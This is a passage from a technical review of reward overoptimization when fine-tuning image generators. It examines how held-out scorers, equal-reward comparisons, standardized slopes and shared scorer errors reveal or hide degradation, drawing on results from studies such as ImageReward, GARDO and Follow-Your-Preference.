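TDPO and TDPO-R did better than AlignProp and DDPO in all three pairings, but in two of them both scorers are built on CLIP-H. If tuning exploits a weakness that both scorers inherited from CLIP-H, both scores rise and the plot shows no sign of overoptimization. A rise in these pairings is therefore only weak evidence of better images, though a fall in the held-out score would still be informative, since a shared weakness can't explain why the scorers diverge. The first pairing is the only one that crosses backbone families, so it deserves more weight than the other two.

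Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on prompts not used in tuning, with the aesthetic predictor as the training reward. One set had eight new animals, including a snail, a lobster and a jellyfish. The other had four harder prompts, which tested colour with a green rabbit, count with four wolves in a park, composition with a cat beside a dog, and location with a dog on the moon. Their methods kept their lead on the new prompts. This is some evidence that the result wasn't specific to the 45 training animals, but twelve prompts are a small sample of what people ask a generator to draw.

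They also compared images directly, after tuning with each method on the aesthetic predictor until the images scored within 0.1 of 7. They used seed 42 throughout. AlignProp's images all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". The images from TDPO and TDPO-R included both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds. Since all the methods had reached about the same score, a higher score can't explain why AlignProp's and DDPO's images were less varied.

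### Equal reward, not equal steps

After the same number of training steps, two methods can be at very different points on their curves, and a slow method may look safe only because it has barely begun to optimize. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one version of DDPO updated the generator twice for every 256 images and the other updated it 100 times. The second version learned faster but overoptimized more. Clark and colleagues report that their gradient method maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

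He et al. show how much this can matter. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

| Generator | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, KL penalty and altered reward scaling | 0.81 | 10.17 |
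| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The fair comparison is between the two runs that reached a training reward of 0.95. Of these, GARDO scores 2.54 points higher on HPSv3 than GRPO without a penalty, but still below the base model. At equal steps, the run with a KL penalty on every image is the only one to beat the base model on HPSv3, but it reached a training reward of only 0.81, which is 56 percent of the others' gain. It might have lost its lead by the time it reached 0.95, and the other two might have scored just as well when they passed 0.81.

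Two methods' checkpoints will rarely have exactly the same training reward, so the evaluator can interpolate along each curve or accept a small tolerance, such as Zhang and colleagues' 0.1. If one method's training reward peaks lower than the other's, the comparison should stop at the highest reward that both reached.

Speed comparisons also make more sense at equal reward. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, report that their method reached a comparable aesthetic score in 30 percent of the time its strongest competitor needed. They optimize the starting noise for each image rather than the generator's weights, but they check the result with held-out scorers in the same way.

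### Standard deviations and slopes

A "slow rise" means little unless the two axes have comparable units. Even the same scorer, PickScore, evidently appears on different scales in different papers. He et al. report a PickScore of 22.40 for their base model, while *CAST* (2026) reports averages of about 0.9 for four newer generators.

Comparing raw score gaps across scorers can mislead in the same way. *CAST* compares PickScore with GenEval 2, which checks a prompt's requirements one by one, on 307,772 images from those four generators. The gap between the highest and lowest generator averages was 0.020 on PickScore and 0.095 on GenEval 2, nearly five times as large. But individual PickScores varied much less than individual GenEval 2 scores. After dividing by the standard deviations implied by *CAST*'s figures, the gaps are nearly equal, at roughly 0.5 and 0.6.

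*CAST* concludes that PickScore values are too concentrated to be useful for tuning strong generators, partly because their standard deviation is small relative to their mean. That ratio is a poor measure for a preference scorer, because adding a constant to every score would change the ratio without changing any preference between images.

A better unit is the standard deviation of the base model's own scores. For a scorer $s$ and a checkpoint $k$, the gain is

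$$g_s(k)=\frac{\bar s_k-\bar s_0}{\mathrm{sd}_0(s)},$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the checkpoint's average score, $\bar s_0$ is the base model's average on the same prompts and seeds, and $\mathrm{sd}_0(s)$ is the standard deviation of the base model's scores. It is best to measure that deviation among images of the same prompt. Otherwise, a mixture of easy and hard prompts makes the unit larger and every gain smaller.

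With the training reward $s$ and the held-out scorer $h$ in these units, the slope between two consecutive checkpoints is

$$\frac{g_h(k)-g_h(k-1)}{g_s(k)-g_s(k-1)}.$$

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Checkpoint | Training gain | Held-out gain | Average ratio | Slope since last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | | |
| First | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
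| Second | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The average ratio divides the total held-out gain by the total training gain. It is still positive at the second checkpoint because the held-out score is above the base model's, so an evaluator who compared only the base model and the final checkpoint would report a modest success. But the slope from the first checkpoint to the second is $(0.6-0.8)/(3.0-2.0)=-0.2$. The held-out score is falling while the training reward rises, so it has passed its peak.

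If the curve has a single peak, the table shows only that it lies somewhere between the base model and the second checkpoint, possibly after the first. Closer checkpoints narrow the range, which is the main reason to save many of them. Clark and colleagues saw the same sequence by eye when they tuned on the aesthetic predictor, as the images first improved and later collapsed into high-scoring near-copies of one another.

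The evaluator also needs to know whether a fall of 0.2 could be due to chance. Suppose the change between the two checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the average change is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.04, and a fall of 0.2 is more than four times that. The standard error is 0.15 with 45 prompts and 0.35 with eight, so in either case the fall could easily be noise. Drawing more seeds per prompt makes each prompt's result more precise, but it can't show how the generator behaves on other prompts.

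A slow rise in the held-out score is harder to judge than a fall because its slope against the training reward is below 1 even when images really improve. As a rough reference, the Gaussian model of selection predicts that choosing base-model images one standard deviation higher on the training reward raises the held-out score by $\rho$ standard deviations on average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scorers on those images. If the correlation is 0.4, ordinary selection would give a slope of 0.4, so a slope of 0.1 is slow.

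The evaluator can check this line without any tuning. Best-of-n with $n=16$ raises the training reward by about 1.8 standard deviations if the scores are Gaussian, and scoring the chosen images with the held-out model shows how much the held-out reward changes with it. A tuned generator can score above the line if it learns to make images the base model almost never produces. The line is also too high wherever the two scorers share mistakes, so it helps with interpreting the curve but shouldn't be used as a pass mark.

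### Declaring one scorer the gold

In the ordinary test, two scorers can disagree because their raters had different preferences. Gao and colleagues ruled out that explanation for language models with a stricter design, in which one scorer labels the other's training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a recent version of this design, also for language models.

An image version would need four steps.

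1. Choose a strong scorer, such as HPSv3, freeze it and treat its scores as true quality.
2. Generate several images for each of many prompts, pair them up, and have the gold scorer pick the better image in each pair.
3. Train a new proxy on those choices, starting from another backbone, and set some pairs aside to measure its accuracy.
4. Tune the generator on the proxy, and score every checkpoint with both the proxy and the gold scorer.

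As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, any gap between the two scores would reflect the proxy's failure to learn its target. New labels would require only running the gold scorer, so researchers could train one proxy on 1,000 pairs and another on 100,000 and compare how much each can be optimized before the gold score falls. They could also test the cross-reward method by evaluating the same checkpoints with an ordinary held-out scorer. Its score should start to fall at about the point where the gold score does. If it kept rising well past that point, the held-out scorer would be a poor warning of overoptimization for that kind of generator.

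As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this full design on image generators. The closest is probably *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. It tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward model, a small network on top of CLIP features trained on AVA's photographs, and evaluates the results with separate oracles. But the reward model was trained on existing data rather than on new pairs labelled by a declared gold scorer, so it may still disagree with the oracles because the two measure different things.

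The proxy's accuracy on the pairs set aside in step 3 would be a poor guide to how long it stays reliable during tuning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* makes the same point about its gold evaluator, which was trained on a fixed collection of stories. Agreement with the labels on those stories doesn't establish that the evaluator's preferences are reliable on what a tuned model writes later. Where a proxy and the gold scorer disagree matters as well as how often, because a proxy that is right on 90 percent of the base model's pairs can still be wrong about the images that tuning makes common. Researchers with a gold scorer can measure this directly by labelling new pairs from each checkpoint and recomputing the proxy's accuracy.

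The gold scorer can also make mistakes, however. If HPSv3 is the gold scorer and the generator learns to produce images that HPSv3 overrates, the gold curve will rise even if the images are no better.

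## What published cross-reward tests found

Most published tests report held-out scores without asking people to rate the same tuned generators. An appendix to the ImageReward paper reports both held-out scores and human ratings. Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, now an old generator, separately with PickScore, ImageReward and the first version of HPS.

### Selection and fine-tuning with the same scorers

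They used each scorer both to pick the best of 64 images and to fine-tune the model with ReFL, their gradient method. Annotators then ranked the images for each prompt. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which the image obtained with the scorer beat the base model's. One set of prompts came from real users and the other from a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts.

| Method and scorer | ImageReward, users' prompts | Win rate | ImageReward, difficult prompts | Win rate |
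|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.106 | | 0.186 | |
| Best-of-64, HPS | 0.627 | 67.2% | 0.679 | 69.2% |
| Best-of-64, PickScore | 0.703 | 72.2% | 0.758 | 72.7% |
| Best-of-64, ImageReward | 1.337 | 73.3% | 1.410 | 74.4% |
| Fine-tuned, HPS | 0.475 | 52.9% | 0.465 | 52.9% |
| Fine-tuned, PickScore | 0.462 | 56.9% | 0.491 | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ImageReward | 0.607 | 58.4% | 0.482 | 58.7% |

In the HPS and PickScore rows, ImageReward is a held-out scorer with a different backbone from the other two. After best-of-64, both ImageReward and the raters ranked PickScore above HPS on both sets of prompts. After fine-tuning, they disagreed on users' prompts. ImageReward scored the HPS-tuned generator higher, 0.475 against 0.462, but the PickScore-tuned generator had the higher win rate with raters, 56.9 percent against 52.9.

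That flip is weak evidence by itself. On the difficult prompts, PickScore still did better on both the held-out scores and the win rates. Xu and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. They report a variance of about 1 for ImageReward's scores, so an average over 466 images, the number of user prompts in their main evaluation, would have a standard error of about 0.05. The gap of 0.013 between the two tuned generators is about a quarter of that. A win rate from 466 comparisons would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the raters' four-point gap is uncertain too. The safer conclusion is that the ImageReward scores showed no difference between the two generators, and that the raters may have found a small one.

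The same table shows a larger discrepancy that is harder to attribute to chance. On users' prompts, best-of-64 with HPS raised the held-out score by 0.52, and fine-tuning with HPS raised it by 0.37, or 71 percent as much. But the win rate was 17.2 points above an even split after best-of-64 and only 2.9 points above it after fine-tuning, or 17 percent as much. With PickScore, fine-tuning achieved 60 percent of the held-out gain from best-of-64 but only 31 percent of the win-rate margin. The difficult prompts show the same discrepancy. Fine-tuning did improve the images, as the held-out score indicated, but that score made the improvement look much closer to that of best-of-64 than the raters' judgments did.

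Overoptimization would explain this, because best-of-64 can only choose among images that the base model already makes, while fine-tuning can move the generator towards images that several scorers overrate. But the same result could occur without overoptimization if tuning repaired a few terrible images and left the rest alone. The average score would then rise a lot while the win rate barely moved, because each repaired image counts as only one win. A histogram of per-prompt score changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

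In the last row, on the difficult prompts, the generator tuned on ImageReward scores lower on ImageReward than the one tuned on PickScore, again by a tiny margin, even though it had the higher win rate. Its gain on ImageReward was 0.50 on users' prompts from DiffusionDB, the source of the tuning prompts, but only 0.30 on the difficult set. Much of what the generator learned therefore didn't carry over to new kinds of prompt.

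Xu and colleagues also used human raters to evaluate one method, RAFT, over several rounds of training, which is rare. RAFT generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the generator on the images that ImageReward scores highest, and repeats. On users' prompts, its win rate against the base model was 49.9 percent after one round, 30.9 percent after two and 21.0 percent after three. They attribute the decline to overfitting. They don't report HPS or PickScore for each round, so their results don't show whether a held-out scorer would have detected the decline. The decline may also come partly from repeatedly training a generator on its own images, which can do harm even when the scorer is accurate.

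### Held-out scores that fall

The clearest falls come from training rewards that ignore how the image looks. Besides GenEval, He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested words correctly, with the reward

$$r=\max\!\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right).$$

$N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters the prompt asks for, and $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. If the prompt asks for "GARDO" and the image says "GARD", adding the missing letter takes one edit, so the reward is 0.8. An image with the correct text gets a reward of 1 even if the rest of the image is bad.

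After 600 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, this reward had risen from 0.58 to 0.93. All five held-out scores had fallen:

| Held-out scorer | Base model | After tuning on text |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.07 | 4.67 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 |

He et al. scored four images for each of 200 prompts from DrawBench, a standard test set, and ran no human study. The images in the paper have visible noise and blurred backgrounds, which supports the scores. The five scorers include models built on CLIP, BLIP and Qwen2-VL, so a quirk of one backbone is unlikely to explain the scores.

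CLIPScore was less useful when the model was tuned on GenEval. Scores from HPSv3, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all fell again, but CLIPScore rose from 28.2 to 28.4. GenEval and CLIPScore both measure whether the image contains what the prompt describes, so both can easily rise while the image gets uglier.

In the same paper, a held-out score rose and then fell when He et al. repeated the GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. They reported two checkpoints of a run with a KL penalty.

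| Checkpoint | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 5.07 |
| 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 4.55 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps, GenEval rose by 0.18 and every held-out score in the table fell. An evaluator who compared only the base model and the last checkpoint would have found a modest improvement on HPSv3 and ImageReward but a decline on PickScore. Including the middle checkpoint shows that the generator had passed its peak on all three. The first 400 steps raised these three preference scores but lowered the score from the aesthetic predictor, which rates looks alone. Without a KL penalty, the same algorithm reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, and HPSv3 fell to 5.66.

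GARDO, the paper's proposed method, delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. When He and colleagues used GARDO to tune on text, HPSv3 was 9.75 after 600 steps, just above the base model's score. Between steps 600 and 1,400, the text reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell to 9.51, just below the base model's score, and PickScore fell from 22.41 to 22.31. These changes are small and the paper gives no intervals, but both scores fell, and neither scorer was used in training.

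Han and colleagues offer a general explanation for such falls, which they call manifold drift. In their account, tuning should make the base model produce its better images more often, but FlowDPO can push the generator towards images that the base model would almost never make, where it has learned little about how real pictures look. On a toy problem, they show that FlowDPO moved samples towards the preferred regions but also away from the data that the model had learned to imitate. They concede that leaving the base model's range can be an improvement if the base model is weak, so drift alone doesn't establish harm.

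Han and colleagues' own method, ThermoDPO, adds a term that holds the generator near the preferred images in its training pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a guidance scale of 4.5, they report gains of 47.5 percent in text accuracy and 16.0 percent in the average of four metrics. An average can rise while one of the four metrics falls, so checking for overoptimization requires the separate scores.

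### Held-out scores that stall

Hong and colleagues found falls and stalls side by side in a different kind of generator. They tuned Janus-Pro, which builds an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, with reinforcement learning on four rewards:

- HPSv2;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are in the picture;
- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
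- HPSv2 and the object detector together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plot the HPSv2 run only to 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterwards.

| Training reward | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor | Object detector, ORM |
| Object detector | Object detector | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA |

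DeQA scores technical image quality. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but Hong and colleagues still found that its images looked unrealistic and oversaturated. Three other scorers, PickScore, UnifiedReward, and VQAScore, showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a model's answer to a question about the picture.

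Whether the HPSv2 run looks overoptimized therefore depends on the held-out scorer. The aesthetic predictor alone would have indicated no problem, but PickScore stalled and the object detector's score fell. The PickScore stall is the most interesting of these results because PickScore and HPSv2 both predict human preference and share the CLIP-H backbone. If anything, a weakness inherited from CLIP-H should have raised both scores.

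Tuning on a reward didn't consistently raise every metric in the same family, although Hong and colleagues summarize their curves by saying that tuning mainly improves the family that matches the reward. They classify VQAScore with the object detector and ORM, but it didn't rise consistently even when they tuned on one of those two. PickScore is in the same family as HPSv2 but didn't rise consistently with it. Some of the gains were therefore specific to the individual scorer or to the metrics most similar to it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends to the 1-billion-parameter version, although tuning it on the detector also raised ORM.

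No human raters compared the tuned generators, and scores from an automatic judge make the results harder to interpret. GPT-4o rated images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge.

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Janus-Pro, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller Janus-Pro, tuned on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
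| Larger Janus-Pro, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger Janus-Pro, tuned on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

After tuning, GPT-4o rated the larger generator's images higher on aesthetics but lower on consistency and realism, which is consistent with overoptimization. For the smaller generator, all three ratings rose, even though its detector and ORM scores fell during training. The untuned smaller generator may have been so weak that almost any tuning helped on these prompts, or GPT-4o may also give vivid pictures higher ratings. Hong and colleagues saw malformed objects under every reward they tried, and a small test with pairs of clean and faulty images suggests that most existing scorers detect them poorly.

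Held-out scores can also stall because there was little optimization. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), tuned several generators on HPSv2 and held out PickScore and ImageReward. With Stable Diffusion 3, two standard gradient methods, ReFL and DRTune, raised the training reward by only 0.7 to 0.8 points. PickScore fell by between 0.03 and 0.07, and ImageReward rose by at most 0.04. Without intervals, the held-out scores are best read as flat, which is compatible with slight damage, slight improvement or no visible change in the images.

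Before treating a stalled held-out score as overoptimization, an evaluator has to rule out an insensitive scorer. The ImageReward appendix suggests a way to do that. If best-of-n selection with the training reward clearly raises the held-out score but tuning to the same reward doesn't, the scorer can detect this kind of improvement and the tuned generator isn't making it.

### Held-out scores that rise with the training reward

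Kim and Sim got much larger gains with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker generator. These are their results for four existing gradient methods on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. They call the training reward HPSv2 in the text and HPSv2.1 in the tables.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
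| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |

Kim and Sim write that AlignProp and DRaFT-LV raised the training reward while the other rewards fell, which they treat as mild reward hacking. But in their tables, ImageReward rose in every case for both methods, while PickScore fell on both prompt sets with AlignProp and on one with DRaFT-LV. The tables include 16 comparisons between an existing method and an untuned model, covering three generators and two prompt sets. PickScore fell in seven, while ImageReward rose in 15 and stayed the same in one.

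The methods that raised the training reward most also raised the held-out scores most. ReFL and DRTune gained more than 11 points on HPSv2.1, the training reward, and both held-out scores rose too. Plotted as a single curve, these results would show no sign of a peak in the held-out scores, but each method could be at a different stage of its own curve.

Scores that rise together can't be interpreted without outside evidence. ReFL may have made much better images than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is plausible given that generator's age. Or it may have found features, such as strong colour, that all three scorers overrate. Either would produce the same table, and adding scorers with the same weakness wouldn't show which had happened. Kim and Sim acknowledge that using other scorers in place of human preference is meaningful only if the scorers have complementary weaknesses. This ambiguity applies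 only to rising scores, because shared overrating can't explain a fall.

For one such case, the ImageReward appendix reports that raters preferred images from the HPS-tuned and PickScore-tuned generators, but only 53 to 57 percent of the time.

In earlier tests of *DRaFT*, the gradient method that Clark and colleagues published in 2023, gains on PickScore carried over to HPSv2. But when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, using the same 45 animal names, the images from the same random seed looked quite different. Tuning on HPSv2 generally produced more colourful and less photographic images. Clark and colleagues judged these differences by eye. If all three scorers measured only quality, the results should have looked more alike, so at least some of the tuning must have fitted the images to each scorer's biases. Three years later, Hong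 and colleagues saw the same oversaturated colours when they tuned Janus-Pro on HPSv2, which suggests that the bias comes from the scorer and not from one generator.

Han and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is also hard for a person to see. A reward for correct text measures only the text, so the damage to the rest of the picture is obvious when the generator drifts. PickScore scores the whole image, so a generator tuned on it can drift in ways that raise the score and still make images that look good. This argument is based on how the rewards work and needs testing, but it would explain why the most dramatic published failures come from narrow rewards such as GenEval and text accuracy.

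Kim and Sim propose a warning sign that doesn't require another scorer during training. They measure how sharply the training reward $r$ drops when someone makes the worst possible tiny change to an image:

$$S=\mathbb E_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $\epsilon$ is a change to its pixels, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. In practice they find $\epsilon$ with one step against the reward's gradient. A large $S$ means that the high score depends on details a viewer might not notice, much as imperceptible changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it. Their method tunes the generator on the lowest reward within the limit $\rho$, so the generator no longer gains from fragile high scores. It also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights.

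Kim and Sim tracked $S$ while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and found correlations of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so sharper rewards went with lower held-out scores. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a training run will be strongly correlated. They also can't provide the independent evidence needed to interpret rising scores, because Kim and Sim tested $S$ against PickScore and ImageReward, which doesn't show that it would detect a mistake those two models share with HPSv2.

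Adding Kim and Sim's method to an existing tuning method raised both held-out scores in every comparison. Some of the gains printed in the tables don't match the scores beside them, and for DRTune on the HPSv2 prompts the table gives an ImageReward score of 1.452 where the text gives 0.903, so that result can't be used as evidence. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, tuned with and without the method. The raters preferred the images made with it 57 to 65 percent of the time for looks and 57 to 68 percent for matching the prompt, though Kim and Sim warn that the study is too small for firm conclusions. The raters didn't compare tuned images with images from the untuned generators, so the study doesn't show whether tuning improved SDXL's images, even though all its scores had risen.

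## When the held-out scorer shares the training reward's errors

When a held-out scorer's errors are correlated with the training reward's, it overstates the improvement, as the Gaussian model of selection showed. If people dislike what both scorers overrate, the held-out score can even rise while the images get worse. To see this, write the training reward $s$ and the held-out scorer $h$ as

$$s=Q+S+U,\qquad h=Q+S+V.$$

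$Q$ is quality, $S$ is the error that the two scorers share (unrelated to Kim and Sim's sharpness measure), and $U$ and $V$ are the errors peculiar to each. All four are independent and normally distributed. Mild tuning makes high-scoring images somewhat more common, as if each of the base model's images received a weight of $e^{\lambda s}$ with a small $\lambda$. The ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective has exactly this form, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. The average of any quantity $X$ then moves by $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)$, so for each unit of gain on the training reward it moves by

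$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

Let $Q$ and $S$ each have variance 1 and $U$ variance 2, which gives the training reward a variance of 4.

| Quantity | Covariance with $s$ | Change per unit of training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score, $Q+S+V$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| True quality, if it equals $Q$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| True quality, if it equals $Q-1.5S$ | −0.5 | −0.125 |

If people are indifferent to $S$, half of the held-out gain is real. In the last row, people dislike $S$, which might be colour saturation in images that are already as vivid as anyone wants. Quality then falls, but the held-out score still rises by 0.5. In general, if true quality is $Q-cS$, it falls whenever $c\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is larger than $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$.

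Scoring more images with the same two models wouldn't reveal the problem. If $V$ also has variance 2, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Their variances and correlation would be the same if quality had variance 2 and the scores shared no error. In that case, the held-out score would still rise by 0.5 per unit of training gain, but all of that rise would come from better quality.

### Several scorers, few independent opinions

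Adding held-out scorers helps less than it seems to if their errors are correlated. Suppose $n$ scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $r$. The error of their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}{n},\quad\text{the same as for}\quad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent scorers. Four scorers with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth $4/2.8$, or about 1.4. An unlimited number of them would be worth only $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. The 0.6 is an illustration and not a measurement. Nor can an evaluator read $r$ off the correlation between two sets of scores, because scorers that are both right also agree.

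Even $n_{\text{eff}}$ overstates how much evidence the held-out scorers provide when the training reward shares their common error. If every held-out scorer contains the same $S$, averaging a hundred of them removes their separate errors but not $S$. The average still rises by 0.5 when quality rises by 0.25.

How much this matters depends on how large $S$ is for real scorers and where it comes from. Two scorers could inherit the same mistake from a shared backbone, or learn it from the same images and prompts or from different raters with the same bias.

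### Inpainting models tuned on HPSv2's choices

The most direct sign of a shared error comes from two studies of inpainting, which fills in a missing region of an image. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidate fillings for each masked image and its prompt. A scorer picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the inpainting model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely. They repeated this with nine scorers and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4, the outside judge, gave up to 40 points for aesthetics, 30 for structure and 30 for matching the prompt.

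When HPSv2 picked the pairs, more training data or more candidates per image kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. Shen and colleagues suggest that the four scorers share some biases. All except HPSv2 were held out in this run, so a cross-reward test with those three would have found no problem.

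That is just what the model predicts when people dislike $S$, but the result depends on GPT-4 being right. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the study, checked the judge against volunteers on 500 pairs of inpainted images. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for HPSv2, 80 for PickScore and 77 for ImageReward. The lead is modest, and the pairs were a random sample of inpainting results. Nobody asked people to rate the images from late in the HPSv2 run, where the judge and the scorers disagreed.

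A second argument for shared biases in these papers is weaker. Shen and colleagues point out that models trained on HPSv2's choices did well on public scorers, coming first or second in four of 12 comparisons with BrushNet and nine of 12 with FLUX.1 Fill. But two of BrushNet's four high places were on HPSv2 itself, and with FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 also rated the HPSv2-trained model highest. These are some of the BrushNet results on one benchmark, BrushBench:

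| Scorer that picked the training pairs | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 27.51 | 22.13 | 12.72 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 12.89 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 12.89 | 5.75 | 82.7 |

Selecting with HPSv2 raised the ImageReward and HPSv3 scores but barely changed PickScore, and GPT-4's rating rose by about as much as it varies between repeated evaluations. Selecting with PickScore raised GPT-4's rating the most but lowered the HPSv2 score. On the other benchmark, GPT-4's rating also rose and the HPSv2 score also fell. An evaluator who tuned on PickScore and held out HPSv2 would have seen a sign of overoptimization in the run that GPT-4 rated best.

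The two scorers' different preferences may explain this. Training on HPSv2's choices gave brighter, more detailed and more vivid images than training on PickScore's. GPT-4 rated the colour of BrushNet's images 81.3 after training on HPSv2's choices and 70.6 after training on PickScore's, and a second judge, Qwen3-VL, found a smaller difference in the same direction. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so training on HPSv2's choices made them too vivid. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, on which the same effect looked good.

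Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the two scorers' training data. They had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from each dataset and compared the images people chose with the rejected ones.

| Chosen minus rejected | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (trained HPSv2) | 1.41 | 3.65 | 4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic (trained PickScore) | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.19 |

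This explains well why HPSv2 gives vivid images higher scores. It doesn't explain why PickScore would favour muted ones, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues claim, because Pick-a-Pic's users showed almost no preference either way. Images from models tuned on PickScore may only look muted beside those from models tuned on HPSv2, since the colour ratings don't include the untuned models. In any case, HPSv2 and PickScore started from the same CLIP-H network, so the difference between them probably comes from the preference data.

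It also means that vividness can't be the error the scorers share, and neither paper identifies that error. Yuan and colleagues found that combining scorers didn't remove it entirely. Their ensemble ranks the candidates separately by each of the nine scorers and averages the ranks. For FLUX.1 Fill, eight of the nine scorers rated this method above a rival method of combining the scorers and training on them, but GPT-4 gave it 87.6 points and the rival 88.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the tuned model was still exploiting the ensemble. The difference in GPT-4's scores is under one point, and BrushNet's results were more mixed, so this is only a hint that averaging leaves $S$ in place.

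### Raters who rank attractive faces higher

The inpainting studies do not name the shared error. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) examine a specific one in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, and look for it first in people. They recruited 51 participants online and kept 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing all were AI-generated, but two faces in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

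The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that defects in generated images couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the bias but didn't remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

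To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate contests scored by Elo, the rating system from chess. The contests matched less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1) against more attractive generated faces (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. The lead was 131 points among participants given the aesthetic instruction and still 117 among those told to judge fidelity.

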